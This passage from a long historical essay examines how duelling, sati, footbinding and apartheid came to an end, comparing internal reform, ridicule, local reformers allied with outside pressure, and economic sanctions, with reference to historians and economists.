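Newspapers and cartoonists found this very funny, but duelling did not stop at once. In 1840 the Earl of Cardigan wounded an army captain in a duel, and the House of Lords acquitted him the next year on a technicality. Opponents then founded an association to discourage duelling, which recruited peers, members of parliament and many officers.

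In July 1843 Lieutenant Alexander Munro shot his brother-in-law, Lieutenant-Colonel David Fawcett, in a duel after a family quarrel, and Fawcett died two days later. The case caused an outcry, especially because the government refused Fawcett's widow a pension. Until then, an officer who refused to duel had put his career at risk. In 1844 the government amended the Articles of War, the army's disciplinary code, so that officers who duelled faced dismissal. The amended articles also stated that an honourable man could apologise for an insult or accept an apology.

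The last fatal duel between Englishmen took place in 1845. The men in the fatal duel of 1852 were French exiles, although a critic in The New York Review of Books writes of one English gentleman killing another that year. Duelling never revived in Britain, even though no outside power prevented it. The French and the Germans kept duelling for decades, so British gentlemen were not copying their neighbours either.

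### Three explanations

Appiah attributes the end of duelling to a change in the meaning of honour, which he defines as an entitlement to respect under a shared code. Critics had called duelling irrational and unchristian for centuries, but gentlemen had fought anyway. In an interview with Big Think, he says duelling ended partly because it went from something honour required to something ridiculous.

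According to Inside Story, duelling lost its prestige as newspapers exposed the gentry's foibles to a much wider public, which laughed at them. Men of lower rank also began to describe their own disputes in the language of duelling, so it no longer marked anyone out as a gentleman. Appiah borrows Oscar Wilde's remark that war will keep its fascination as long as people think it wicked and lose its popularity once they think it vulgar.

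The historian Donna Andrew gives more credit to the critics. In a 1980 article on the opposition to duelling in England, she traces a long campaign by religious and commercial writers who rejected a separate code for gentlemen and wanted everyone to obey the same law. They thought a man's first duties were to God, his family and the people he did business with, and that real courage lay in self-control.

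These two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the critics Andrew describes may have created the public whose ridicule gentlemen came to fear. The religious objections were old, so they cannot explain the timing by themselves. But ridicule works only if the target cares what the people laughing think. By the 1830s the middle classes had newspapers, votes and a good deal of money, and many of them were devout. New Humanist also partly credits the spread of democracy and the new power of public opinion.

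Appiah's critics think he underrates the moral arguments. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books accepts that changes in social class helped to dissolve the old code, but doubts that moral argument was irrelevant or that a new code of honour replaced the old one. Another critic, writing for the Carnegie Council, complains that "honour" in Appiah's book often means little more than reputation. This seems fair, but it may not matter much for explaining why duelling stopped, since fear of looking foolish can stop a man from duelling even if his principles have not changed.

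Allen and Reed explain duelling as a test of trustworthiness. In the period they study, powerful men handed out government posts to people they could not easily supervise. A patron wanted someone with a lot of what economists call social capital, meaning the connections and good name that a man builds up over years and forfeits if he cheats. Patrons could not observe this directly. But a man with a great deal of social capital would accept a challenge, because he would lose it by refusing, while a man with little would refuse rather than risk his life.

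This explains several features of duelling. A trivial insult could lead to a duel because the quarrel itself did not matter. Shopkeepers could not take part because they were not candidates for high office. Duels could also become less deadly over time, since the test needed only enough danger to deter the uncommitted.

On this theory, duelling should fade when governments start to choose officials by merit. The dates in Britain do not fit very well. The report that recommended competitive examinations for the civil service appeared in 1854, open competition became the general rule only in 1870, and wealthy men could buy army commissions until 1871. By then duelling had been over for a generation. Patronage had been shrinking slowly since the 1780s, so the theory may explain part of the decline, but it does not explain why duelling ended in the 1840s.

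### Germany and the American South

In Germany, duelling lasted until the First World War, which is a problem for all three explanations. Germany had a large commercial middle class, active churches and many satirical magazines. Prussia, its biggest state, had been examining candidates for senior official posts since the eighteenth century, long before Britain did.

The comparison with Germany most weakens the idea that duelling died out because it spread down the social scale. It spread that way in Germany too, through student fencing clubs and the army reserve. Lawyers and professors took it up, and even the socialist leader Ferdinand Lassalle died in a duel in 1864. Imitation made duelling more desirable there, because a professional man who duelled was claiming equality with the nobility.

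The army probably accounts for much of the difference. In 1874 Emperor Wilhelm I declared that he would tolerate neither an officer who wantonly insulted a comrade nor one who could not defend his own honour. An officer who refused a challenge could lose his commission, and middle-class men badly wanted commissions in the reserve. Britain had reversed these incentives thirty years earlier. Ridicule may not have been enough to end duelling there without the army's new rules, but the army would have been unlikely to change them if its officers had still firmly supported the code.

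Duelling became rare in the northern states in the decades after Hamilton's death, but southern politicians and newspaper editors kept fighting duels until after the Civil War of 1861–65. John Lyde Wilson, a former governor of South Carolina, published a set of rules for duels, which First Things' *Rules and Reasons for Duelling* dates to 1837. He hoped to save lives, but he worked within the code, teaching seconds how to settle quarrels before anyone fired.

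The South was full of evangelical Christians and sold its cotton on a world market, so religion and commerce were not enough to end duelling. Patronage was not enough to keep it going either, since northern politicians handed out government jobs to their supporters just as freely as southern ones did, yet rarely fought duels. The South differed in having a slaveholding elite, whose members were used to commanding others and very sensitive to disrespect. This fits Appiah's view that the opinion of a man's own circle matters most, because in the South that circle still admired men who fought.

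The American South and Germany both gave up duelling around the time of a crushing military defeat. The victors had not fought to end duelling, so this was not external coercion in the sense used here. But defeat weakened the Southern planters and the German officer corps, who had upheld the duelling code. *The Honor Code* (2013), a review of Appiah's book in the journal Mind, describes the First World War as the standard explanation for the loss of respect for honour in general. Britain is therefore a much better example of reform from within than the South or Germany.

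### Why duelling was easier to end than slavery

Even the British example supports only part of Mill's argument. The people who had the custom ended it themselves, and it did not return. But they did not face much labour or danger in ending it. Giving up duelling made a gentleman's life safer, and once his friends had given it up too, he lost almost nothing by doing so. A reform can evidently last without an arduous struggle.

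Duelling was also unusually easy to reform because the duellists mainly harmed one another. Their widows and children suffered too, but the men at risk were largely the same men who sat in Parliament, commanded regiments and decided what counted as honourable. Once enough of them wanted to stop, nobody could overrule them.

The British gentry succeeded in reforming duelling, a custom that was killing members of their own class. This is weak evidence that a ruling class will give up a profitable practice that kills other people. Slave owners stood to lose a fortune if slavery ended, whereas hardly anyone profited much from duelling. Slaves also had no seats in Parliament, and owners' respect for one another did not depend on how slaves felt about slavery.

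## The case for outside pressure with local reformers: sati and footbinding

People who suffer under a practice but have no say in the laws that uphold it can sometimes find help abroad. On the alliance view, outside pressure works mainly when it supports people who are already campaigning. The best-known version of this idea is in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), by the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink. They called the pattern a boomerang because campaigners who fail at home seek support abroad and bring it back to strengthen their campaign.

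### The boomerang model

E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* describes the route as local, then international, then local again. In more detail, it runs like this:

1. Local campaigners demand a change, and somebody blocks them, often their own government.
2. They ask organisations abroad for help, and send them evidence.
3. Those organisations win over foreign governments or international institutions.
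4. The foreign governments or institutions press whoever is blocking the change.
5. If the pressure works, the local campaigners get their reform and can watch whether officials carry it out.

Outsiders supply the leverage, while local campaigners know where the practice is hidden and which arguments their neighbours will accept, and they stay when the outsiders lose interest.

Where there are no local campaigners, nobody inside the country asks foreigners to put pressure on its government. Foreigners may still press for a reform, but the government can satisfy them with a law for show, as Brazil did in 1831, because few people inside the country will report that officials are ignoring it.

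Foreign organisations can also start a campaign and then look for local partners, a pattern that *Inverting the Boomerang* (2016) describes as running from international to local and back to international. A history of such a campaign could list the same participants as a history of an ordinary boomerang campaign, even though the local partners played a much smaller part.

### Counting the burnings

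Sati, which the British spelled "suttee", is the burning of a Hindu widow on her husband's funeral pyre. In the early nineteenth century the East India Company, a British trading firm, ruled Bengal. It had promised to leave its subjects' religions alone, and many officials feared that breaking the promise would cause a revolt.

In 1813 the Company told its magistrates to separate "legal" burnings from "illegal" ones. A widow could burn if she chose to, but the police had to stop the burning if she was under 16, pregnant, drugged or being forced. Later orders added conditions, such as care for her small children.

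From 1815 officials also compiled yearly returns. They recorded 378 burnings in Bengal that year and 839 in 1818. The number then fell to 575 in 1823 and 463 in 1828. *The Many Faces of Sati in the Early Nineteenth Century*, by the historian Yang (1987), used these returns to find out who the women were. Bengal had over 90% of the cases in British India, most of them near Calcutta. The city's suburbs and three nearby districts together averaged about 262 a year between 1815 and 1821.

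The rules of 1813 may have encouraged sati in some families, but the returns don't show how many. Critics at the time thought the rules had made things worse, because a policeman standing beside the pyre looked like government approval. Recorded burnings did more than double in three years, but there are no comparable returns from before the rules, and local police were still learning to report cases. Cholera also struck Bengal in 1817, which left more widows. Recorded burnings then fell by 45% in ten years with the rules still in force.

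Sati was always rare. In 1824, about 250,000 Hindu women in the Bengal Presidency became widows, and roughly 600, or about 0.2%, died by sati. Even in Hughli, one of the worst districts, Yang puts the share at 0.7%. Nearly half of the women who died were 50 or older. Brahmins, the priestly caste, made up 41% of the cases in 1823, but 51% were Sudras, the lowest of the four traditional orders.

Many of the women were also poor, so the common explanation that relatives pushed widows onto the pyre for their inheritance can account for only some of the deaths. Hindu law in Bengal gave a widow without sons a claim on her husband's estate, and the motive was sometimes real, but many of these husbands left almost nothing. Because of this poverty, far fewer people had money at stake in sati than in slavery, which made sati an easier target for reformers.

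### Roy's advice and Bentinck's ban

The best-known Indian opponent of sati was Rammohun Roy, a Bengali Brahmin and religious reformer. According to the Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive, he reportedly saw his brother's widow burn in 1811 and vowed to end the custom. In 1818 he published a tract written as a conversation between a defender and an opponent of sati.

Roy argued from Hindu scripture. Manu, the most respected of the ancient lawgivers, told widows to live austerely, which ruled out burning themselves. Other texts praised burning, but as a choice made for a heavenly reward, and Roy ranked acts done for reward below acts done without it. He added that families in Bengal often tied the widow down, which no scripture permitted. Mrityunjay Vidyalankar, a Brahmin scholar who advised the British courts on Hindu law, had already given a similar opinion in 1817.

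British missionaries had also been collecting figures on sati since 1803, and their allies in Parliament took up the cause. The University of Nottingham describes Hindu reformers and missionaries as campaigning together.

Lord William Bentinck became governor-general in 1828 and asked his officials whether a ban on sati would be safe. He set out his conclusions in a memorandum of 8 November 1829, reprinted as *On Ritual Murder in India, 1829*. In it he describes a conversation with Roy, whom he calls a "warm advocate" of abolishing sati, but who advised him against a public law. Roy thought the police could suppress the practice "quietly and unobservedly" by putting difficulties in its way. He expected an open ban to make Hindus think that the British had tolerated their religion only until they were strong enough to attack it, and that they would soon force Christianity on them.

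Bentinck agreed that there was much truth in this but went ahead, mainly because he thought the ban was safe. The Company no longer had powerful rivals in India. Its judges had unanimously recommended abolition, and he had heard that nine-tenths of officials outside the capital agreed. Nobody had openly resisted when local magistrates forbade burnings. He also had a low opinion of Bengalis' courage, and admitted that he would have been less confident if most burnings had taken place further north, among what he called "a bold and manly people".

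The regulation of 4 December 1829, reprinted in India of the Past's *Sati Ban Regulation December 1829*, made it a crime to burn or bury a Hindu widow alive. Anyone who helped was guilty of culpable homicide, even if the widow had consented. The News Minute's *The unapologetic combativeness of 1829 Sati regulation* points out that this was harsher than anything Roy had asked for.

Orthodox Hindus in Calcutta petitioned against the regulation. According to World History Commons, they argued that custom and scripture supported sati, that widows chose it out of devotion, and that the government had no business in religion or family life. When Bentinck refused, they appealed to the Privy Council in London, the highest court for British territories overseas. Roy, who had warned against a public ban, now defended it. He helped organise an address of thanks to Bentinck, then sailed to England with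 petitions supporting the ban. The Privy Council upheld it in 1832.

### Who deserves the credit for the ban?

Roy's followers give him much of the credit for the ban on sati. *Abolition of Sati Custom of Hindu Religion*, published by the Sadharan Brahmo Samaj, a branch of the religious movement Roy founded, attributes Bentinck's decision to Roy's explanation of how wicked the practice was. Bentinck's memorandum does not really support this. It relies on the judges, the officials and the strength of British rule, and treats Roy's advice as an objection to overcome.

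Roy mattered more to how the government justified the ban. In the memorandum, Bentinck agreed with Horace Wilson, a British scholar of Sanskrit, that claiming sati was no essential part of Hinduism would be an evasion. Yet the preamble to the regulation states that Hinduism nowhere requires sati as a duty and prefers a life of purity for widows, which is very close to Roy's argument. If no prominent Hindu had been willing to defend the ban, the government would have found it much harder to present it as anything but a Christian attack.

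Bentinck probably would have banned sati without Roy, since he had the power, the motive and the support of his judges, but Roy could hardly have ended it without the Company, because even his quieter plan relied on its police. Both men assumed the government would use coercion, though they differed over how openly it should do so.

Burnings fell by an average of about 38 a year from 1818 to 1828. If that decline had continued, they would have ended around 1841, which would mean the ban saved roughly 2,000 women. But the 1818 figure was exceptionally high, and the 1828 figure was higher than that for 1815. If burnings had stayed at their 1828 level, about 2,300 women would have died every five years.

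Sati fits the boomerang model only loosely. The Company was both a foreign power and the local government, so Roy did not need a foreign state to pressure his own. British missionaries had also begun their campaign before he published anything. The case looks at least as much like the reverse pattern, in which outsiders started early and found a very able local partner.

Histories of such campaigns can easily leave out local reformers, partly because governments keep their own records. What we know about Roy's private advice comes from Bentinck, who was explaining why he had rejected it. Bentinck also wrote that wanting his government to have the credit for the ban was no "dishonest ambition." Roy's fame can also lead historians to overlook other Indian reformers, such as Vidyalankar.

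Nearly all of these accounts leave out the widows. The historian Mani argues in *Contentious Traditions* that the women who burned were the occasion for the debate but marginal to it. British officials, missionaries and educated Indian men were arguing over what counted as Hindu tradition and what a colonial government was for. When witnesses recorded what widows said at the pyre, the women talked about poverty and how people treated widows, not scripture.

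Mani's criticism is fair to most of the participants, although Roy did write at length about how badly Bengali families treated their women. It also applies to the alliance view, whose proponents tend to speak of "local reformers" as if they represented the victims, when in this case they were mostly prosperous men. However, Mani's book is about the debate and, as Dwyer observes in *Pandits, pyres and power*, covers the practice of sati itself less. The outcome of the debate could save widows' lives even if they were absent from it.

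### Sati after 1829

Cases of sati fell quickly after the ban. Yang reports that districts that had seen many burnings soon recorded only one or two. The true decline was probably somewhat smaller, because the government had stopped its systematic count and families now had a reason to hide burnings. Yang thinks the ban worked, despite the colonial state's weak administration, partly because few people had ever practised sati, even if many admired it, and partly because Indian reformers cooperated.

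The regulation applied only in Bengal. The Company's governments in Madras and Bombay passed bans in 1830, but Indian rulers still governed large parts of India. When Ranjit Singh, the ruler of the Punjab, died in 1839, four of his wives and seven slave women burned with him. In the princely states the Company preferred persuasion to open force. In Jaipur its agent, John Ludlow, worked through allies at court who could argue against sati from Hindu scripture, and the council governing for the child ruler banned it in 1846. Many neighbouring states followed, although Mewar held out until the early 1860s. Jaipur is better evidence for the alliance view than Bengal, because Ludlow needed his allies to get a ban at all.

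Both the ban and popular admiration for sati survived the end of British rule in 1947. Saxena (2023), in *Policing Sati*, uses official files to show that police often struggled to enforce the law. In Rewa in 1951, a crowd forced a widow back onto the pyre after the police had pulled her off, and one officer died of his injuries. In Jaipur the next year, some 50,000 people gathered to watch a burning. Officials talked the woman into leaving by car, then sent out jeeps with loudspeakers to announce that she had changed her mind. In Jodhpur, an army officer's widow did burn, and 100,000 people had visited the site by the end of the week.

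On 4 September 1987 a widow of about 18 named Roop Kanwar burned to death on her husband's pyre in Deorala, a village in Rajasthan. Whether she went willingly is still in dispute. ThePrint describes mass protests against her death, counter-protests and festivals in praise of sati. The state's chief minister had to resign. Parliament passed a new law against sati that year, which also made it a crime to glorify the practice. Saxena notes that the law made the widow herself liable to punishment.

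The prosecutions mostly failed. In 1996 a court at Neem Ka Thana acquitted the people accused over Kanwar's death. Business Recorder reports that a court later cleared 11 people of glorifying sati because nobody had proved that her death was a sati. In October 2024 a special court in Jaipur acquitted eight more, giving them the benefit of the doubt. According to NDTV's *Jaipur Court Giving Benefit Of Doubt Acquits 8*, the case had begun with 45 accused, 25 of whom the court had already acquitted in 2004. The Mooknayak's *Women-Led Orgs Express Disappointment Over Acquittals in Rajasthan's Sati Glorification Cases* reports that women's groups called on the state to appeal.

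In Outlook India's *Celebrating A Death*, the wife of Kanwar's brother says that the family worships Kanwar every year and that their community respects them for it. Attitudes to sati have therefore changed much less than behaviour. But Indian women's organisations had come to defend a ban that began as a colonial decree. In 1987, forty years after British rule ended, they were the ones demanding tougher laws.

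### Footbinding

Chinese families bound girls' feet for centuries. Mothers wrapped a young daughter's feet tightly in cloth, bending the four smaller toes under the sole. In the most extreme form, they also broke down the arch. The damage to the bones was largely permanent.

A family that disliked footbinding faced a similar problem to a gentleman who disliked duelling. Parents believed that a girl with natural feet would not find a good husband, so no family wanted to stop alone. The belief was probably wrong, at least in the countryside. According to the Harvard Gazette (2018), the anthropologist Melissa Brown and her colleagues interviewed elderly Chinese women and found that 99% had married, although only about one-third still had bound feet when they did. In most regions, girls with bound feet were no more likely than others to marry into richer families, although in Sichuan they were.

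Members of pledge societies promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise helped girls with unbound feet find husbands. John MacGowan, a British missionary, started a society for Christian converts in the port of Xiamen in the 1870s. In 1895 Alicia Little, the wife of a British merchant, founded the Natural Foot Society in Shanghai to win over officials and other educated Chinese.

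Chinese reformers were organising too. Kang Youwei, a scholar from the south, refused to bind his own daughters' feet and tried to set up a society in the 1880s. His allies founded a much bigger one in Shanghai in 1897. The next year Kang asked the emperor to ban footbinding, arguing that it weakened China and made foreigners laugh at the country. The court issued an edict in 1902 that only urged people to stop, and the new republic banned the practice in 1912.

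Figures for the decline of footbinding vary widely from place to place. In Ding County, south of Beijing, a survey published by the American sociologist Sidney Gamble showed that the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero by 1919. But Ding was a centre of rural reform, so it may not have been typical. *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, a book on footbinding and girls' work, dates the end of binding for young girls to the mid-twentieth century.

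Keck and Sikkink count the campaign as a forerunner of modern activist networks. However, it was not a boomerang in the strict sense, because no foreign government threatened China over footbinding. Foreigners supplied a model and some organisers, and caused much embarrassment, which Kang turned into an argument for reform. Under this report's definitions, that counts as example rather than coercion, although the missionaries could work in China only because of treaties that European powers had won by war. Local reformers did most of the persuading, and without them a decree from Beijing would have achieved little in the villages.

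Economic change may also have contributed to the decline of footbinding. *Bound Feet, Young Hands* connects binding with the spinning and weaving that girls did at home. Bound feet kept a girl sitting at her work, and cheap factory cloth later made that work worthless. This could explain why footbinding also died out in villages that no anti-footbinding society reached.

Taiwan comes much closer to coercion. *What led to the demise of foot binding* reports that 68% of adult women there had bound feet in 1905 and 11% in 1920. Sparing young girls could not have produced such a steep fall in fifteen years. Many grown women must have taken off their bindings, and doing so could make walking painful or impossible.

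Japan took control of Taiwan in 1895 and at first left the campaign against footbinding to local natural-foot societies. In 1915 it banned the practice and made neighbourhood groups responsible for enforcing the ban. The economists Nora Cheng, Elliott Fan and Tsong-Min Wu also link part of the decline to new sugar-cane railways, which raised the value of women's labour. The local societies came before the ban, which is consistent with the alliance view. But footbinding ended fastest where a colonial police force backed the reformers, and many of the women whose feet the police inspected had not asked for their help.

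### What would count against the alliance view

The alliance view would be hard to defend if coercion often succeeded without local allies. The Manchus, who conquered China in 1644, ordered Chinese men to shave their foreheads and wear a long braid, on pain of death. Resistance was fierce and the order had hardly any local support, yet the style lasted until the dynasty fell in 1912. The Manchus also tried to ban footbinding, but gave up in the 1660s. Officials could see a man's hair in the street, but a girl's feet were hidden at home. Local allies may therefore matter most when a practice is private, because they can see whether people comply when officials can't. Changing a hairstyle is hardly a moral reform, but the Manchu order shows that force alone can change what millions of people do for centuries.

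Small European settlements in Bengal provide another test. Bentinck had heard that the Dutch had never allowed sati at Chinsurah and that the French prevented it at Chandernagore, and he mentions no local campaign in either place. But families from Chandernagore could take the widow into British territory and burn her there, so a ban in one small town may have saved few lives.

Foreign backing can also discredit local reformers. In the 1880s Behramji Malabari, a journalist in Bombay, campaigned against child marriage. He was too weak to win at home, so in 1890 he took his case to London. This was a nearly pure example of the boomerang pattern, in which local activists seek allies abroad to put pressure on their own government. The government of India responded in 1891 by raising the age of consent for girls from 10 to 12. But Malabari's success in London gave his opponents their best argument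 against him, that the law was foreign interference in Hindu life. Bal Gangadhar Tilak, a nationalist leader, won a large following by denouncing the law on those grounds. Prosecutions were rare, and the government grew more cautious about social reform.

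## Who ended apartheid?

Malabari's opponents denounced his law as foreign interference, and white South Africans said the same about sanctions in the 1980s. But the main black liberation movement, the African National Congress (ANC), had been asking for sanctions since 1959. The effect of sanctions is hard to isolate because foreign pressure grew, black South Africans rose against the government, and Soviet communism collapsed, all within about six years. Even so, many people now remember the end of apartheid as the great success of sanctions.

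Apartheid means "apartness" in Afrikaans, the language of the mainly Dutch-descended whites who dominated the government. The National Party came to power in 1948 and soon passed laws that classified everyone by race, banned mixed marriages and fixed where each group could live. Black South Africans, about three-quarters of the population, could not vote in national elections, and the police could arrest them for being in a city without a pass. The government planned to make them citizens of poor rural "homelands" rather than of South Africa.

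| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1977 | The UN Security Council makes an arms embargo compulsory |
| September 1984 | An uprising begins in black townships near Johannesburg and spreads |
| July 1985 | The government declares a partial state of emergency |
| August–September 1985 | Foreign banks refuse to renew loans, and South Africa freezes repayments |
| October 1986 | The US Congress passes the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto |
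| November 1989 | The Berlin Wall opens |
| February 1990 | President F. W. de Klerk legalises the ANC and frees its leader, Nelson Mandela |
| June 1991 | Parliament repeals the main apartheid laws |
| March 1992 | 69% of white voters back negotiations in a referendum |
| April 1994 | South Africans of all races vote, and Mandela becomes president in May |

### Trade, investment and isolation

Trade sanctions are supposed to work by making a policy too expensive for the rulers or their supporters. The American act of 1986 banned South African coal, steel, uranium, textiles and farm goods. Evenett (2002), in *The Impact of Economic Sanctions on South African Exports*, estimated that the act cut American imports from South Africa by a third, using 30 other middle-income countries as a benchmark.

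South Africa found other buyers for much of what the sanctions banned. It sold its coal and steel elsewhere, and when foreign governments banned its gold coins, it sold gold bars. Hefti and Staehelin-Witt, in *Economic Sanctions against South Africa and the Importance of Switzerland*, also suspect that governments chose which goods to ban partly to please their own producers. The United States restricted coal and food, which competed with American products, while the European Community restricted steel, one of its most protected industries. The oil embargo hurt South Africa more. Some oil still got through, but the embargo raised the price of fuel for everyone in the country.

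Hefti and Staehelin-Witt estimate that trade sanctions cost South Africa about 1.3% of gross national product (roughly, national income) a year, and that official financial sanctions cost less than another 0.25%. Unskilled black workers bore most of this cost through lost jobs, while white unemployment stayed very low.

These estimates probably miss some of the cost of preparing for sanctions. The CIA's *South Africa* (1986) judged that two decades of preparation had protected the economy fairly well but had greatly reduced its potential for growth. South Africa had, for instance, built plants to make petrol from coal and developed a large arms industry.

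Disinvestment means that foreign companies sell their South African businesses. American churches, students and city councils campaigned for it, and Hosmer (1986), in *Bankrupting Apartheid*, reports that more than 20 American companies left in 1985. But their factories stayed in South Africa, and large South African firms bought many of the businesses cheaply. Hefti and Staehelin-Witt think the effect on the country's balance of payments was fairly minor.

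Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) measured the campaign's financial effect with an event study, which compares share prices around an announcement with the prices that overall market movements would predict. They found that news of disinvestment and of pressure for it had little visible effect on South African financial markets or on the value of foreign companies operating there. Shares mostly passed from investors who objected to apartheid to investors who did not. However, we can't tell from share prices whether the campaign changed what American politicians were willing to vote for.

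Sporting and cultural isolation cost the economy very little. South Africa missed every summer Olympics from 1964 to 1988, and most official rugby and cricket tours stopped. The isolation affected whites who would never have noticed a fall in coal exports, and showed them that countries they admired regarded them as outcasts. Nobody has a good way to measure its influence.

### The debt crisis

The most serious financial blow came from private banks. By 1985 South Africa owed about $14 billion in short-term foreign debt to more than 300 Western banks. Such loans fall due within months, and borrowers normally repay them by taking out new ones. When the main lenders refused to renew, the government could not pay and froze repayments that September. In February 1986 it agreed to repay 5% of the short-term debt as it fell due, and the banks extended the rest until mid-1987.

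A country in this position has to earn more abroad than it spends there, so its government must hold down imports and growth. South Africa's output grew more slowly than its population after 1986. Capital continued to leave at an average of 2% of GNP a year between late 1986 and early 1991.

The official financial sanctions added little to the outflow of capital, which, as Hefti and Staehelin-Witt point out, peaked in 1985, a year before the main sanctions. More than 80% of foreign direct investment in South Africa consisted of reinvested profits, which the sanctions exempted. The governor of the country's central bank said in 1986 that the new bans mostly put an existing situation into law.

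### Pressure from inside

In 1983 the government offered separate chambers of parliament to Indian and mixed-race South Africans but none to the black majority. Several hundred churches, unions, student groups and neighbourhood associations formed the United Democratic Front (UDF) to oppose the plan. The new constitution took effect in September 1984, just as protests over rents turned into an uprising. Township residents withheld rent, boycotted white-owned shops and drove out the black councillors who worked with the government.

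Black workers won the right to join legal trade unions in 1979, and in 1985 many of the unions formed a national federation, COSATU. The unions were strong because the economy depended on their members. In 1987 more than 250,000 miners went on strike for three weeks, but the mining companies dismissed tens of thousands of them and won.

The uprising did not bring down the government. The army occupied townships, the police detained tens of thousands of people without trial, and by 1988 most of the unrest was under control. But repression was expensive and did not bring investors back.

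The government also could not solve apartheid's labour problem. The Tomlinson Commission, appointed in 1950, concluded that the country must choose between complete separation and integration. Hefti and Staehelin-Witt argue that the boom of the 1960s and 1970s made separation impossible because employers needed black workers in the cities. *Did Economic Sanctions Help End Apartheid in South Africa?*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, adds that by the 1980s white living standards depended on skilled black labour. Parliament abolished the pass laws in mid-1986, a few months before the American sanctions act.

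These problems divided Afrikaners. Hardliners left the National Party in 1982 and founded the Conservative Party. Meanwhile, Afrikaner academics and businessmen travelled abroad to meet the exiled ANC. In 1986 the largest Dutch Reformed Church stopped defending apartheid as biblical, and the Broederbond, a secret society that most cabinet ministers belonged to, circulated a paper arguing that whites could not survive in the long run without sharing power.

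Sanctions may have turned some whites against reform. The Heritage Foundation, in *U.S. Sanctions on South Africa*, claimed that the sanctions had set back the anti-apartheid campaign and reduced American influence. The Conservative Party became the official opposition in May 1987, seven months after the American sanctions act, but it had already been gaining support for years.

### The end of the Cold War

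The National Party had long warned its voters that the ANC would bring communism. The Soviet Union armed the ANC, and many ANC leaders belonged to the South African Communist Party. In Angola, the South African army was fighting Cuban troops armed with Soviet weapons. The arms embargo handicapped South Africa there by preventing it from buying modern fighter aircraft. In December 1988, South Africa, Cuba and Angola agreed that the Cuban troops would leave and that Namibia, which South Africa ruled, would become independent.

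The collapse of the Soviet bloc in 1989 made reform look much safer to white South Africans. It also weakened the ANC's hopes of winning by force and gave Western governments less reason to protect South Africa as an anti-communist ally.

The government had begun to change course before the Berlin Wall opened. Officials had been talking to Mandela in prison since the mid-1980s, and de Klerk released several other senior ANC leaders in October 1989. The end of the Cold War better explains how far he went in February 1990, when he legalised the Communist Party along with the ANC.

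### What de Klerk said and when he acted

De Klerk later described the fall of Soviet communism as an opportunity his government had to take. He accepted that sanctions had damaged the economy but argued that they had delayed change. He also argued that white leaders had come to see apartheid as unjust and unworkable. Mandela valued sanctions much more highly, and on the day of his release he asked other countries to keep them in place.

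Neither man was a neutral witness. De Klerk would not want to look as if foreigners had forced him to give up white rule, while the ANC still needed outside pressure as a bargaining tool.

The dates make some explanations less likely, but do not settle the matter. De Klerk spoke 40 months after Congress passed its sanctions. In *Sanctions on South Africa* (1999), the economist Philip Levy treats this delay and the sanctions' small economic impact as the two main obstacles to crediting them, and concludes that their role was "probably very small". De Klerk also faced no immediate debt deadline, because the banks had agreed in October 1989 to spread repayments over the next four years.

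In a 1989 survey that Hefti and Staehelin-Witt cite, white voters still refused to abandon apartheid despite the sanctions and the debt crisis, and most would not have given in to tougher measures. If outside pressure mattered, it must have worked mainly on ministers and business leaders, who could see how poor the long-term prospects were.

A change of leader probably helped too. President P. W. Botha had faced the same debts and sanctions for years without legalising the ANC. He suffered a stroke in January 1989, and de Klerk replaced him as party leader the next month and as president that September. This could mean that slow economic pressure had no result until someone more flexible took over, or that sanctions hardly mattered.

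The evidence of outside influence is better for the 1992 referendum. De Klerk's campaign warned that a No vote would bring back isolation, and South Africa's cricketers were playing in their first World Cup at the time. The United States and Japan had already lifted their main sanctions, so white voters had something to lose by voting No.

### How often do sanctions work?

In the best-known count, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott (1990) examined 115 cases of economic sanctions since 1914 and classed 40 as successes. Robert Pape re-examined those 40 in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five.

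Pape attributed 18 of the supposed successes to military force. He found that the target had made no meaningful concessions in eight others, that six were commercial disputes, and that three were impossible to decide. The five he accepted as successes are about 4% of the original 115 cases, or 6% of the 85 he considered genuine examples of sanctions. Some of the five were very minor, such as the Soviet Union's release of six British prisoners in 1933.

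The two methods give different results for Rhodesia, the neighbouring white-ruled state. Sanctions cost it about 13% of GNP, far more than South Africa lost, and white rule ended there in 1979. Hufbauer and his co-authors count this as a success for sanctions. Pape credits the guerrilla war, because the government had coped with sanctions for ten years and sought a settlement only when the guerrillas grew stronger.

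Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott scored each case out of four on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and again on how much sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a result of nine or more as a success. Pape counted a case as a success only if no other explanation for the outcome was more credible. Elliott defended the original count, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

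South Africa is not among the 40 successes, since apartheid was still in place when the 1990 edition appeared. Whether it would now qualify depends on a single judgement about how much sanctions contributed. The political result would earn a four, which is multiplied by the score for the sanctions' contribution. Hufbauer and colleagues wrote in 2001 that sanctions made "at best, a modest contribution". On the 1990 scale, a "modest" contribution earned a three, which would bring the total to 12 and make the case a success, while a "minor" one earned a two, which would bring it to eight and make the case a failure. Under Pape's rule, South Africa would probably fail, because the uprising and the end of the Cold War are strong rival explanations. He does suggest that its rulers were unusually vulnerable, because the richest 20% of the population already had 75% of the income, which left little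 to take from the poor to compensate whites.

Later studies still disagree about how often sanctions work. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, extended their data to 174 cases and again found success in about a third. In the Global Sanctions Data Base, which economists first published in 2020 and which relies more on governments' own statements, success rates rose until 1995 and then fell. Thomas Biersteker and colleagues (2016) found that UN sanctions aimed at particular people, groups or goods forced a change of behaviour only about 10% of the time, but succeeded in restricting what the targets could do a little over a quarter of the time.

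These rates are a poor guide to South Africa in any case, because they cover sanctions by governments and international bodies, while the heaviest financial pressure on the country came from private lenders.

### Why the banks left

Under the definitions used here, a bank that stops lending to protect its money is not engaged in external coercion. How much of apartheid's end can be credited to external coercion therefore depends partly on why banks stopped lending.

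The uprising probably drove the banks away. Lenders refused to renew their loans just weeks after the first state of emergency began. Investors had also pulled money out after the police shot protesters at Sharpeville in 1960 and after the Soweto uprising of 1976, when campaigns abroad were much weaker. Willard Butcher, who chaired Chase Manhattan, the first big bank to pull out, later said that the bank had acted to protect its assets and had never meant to bring about change.

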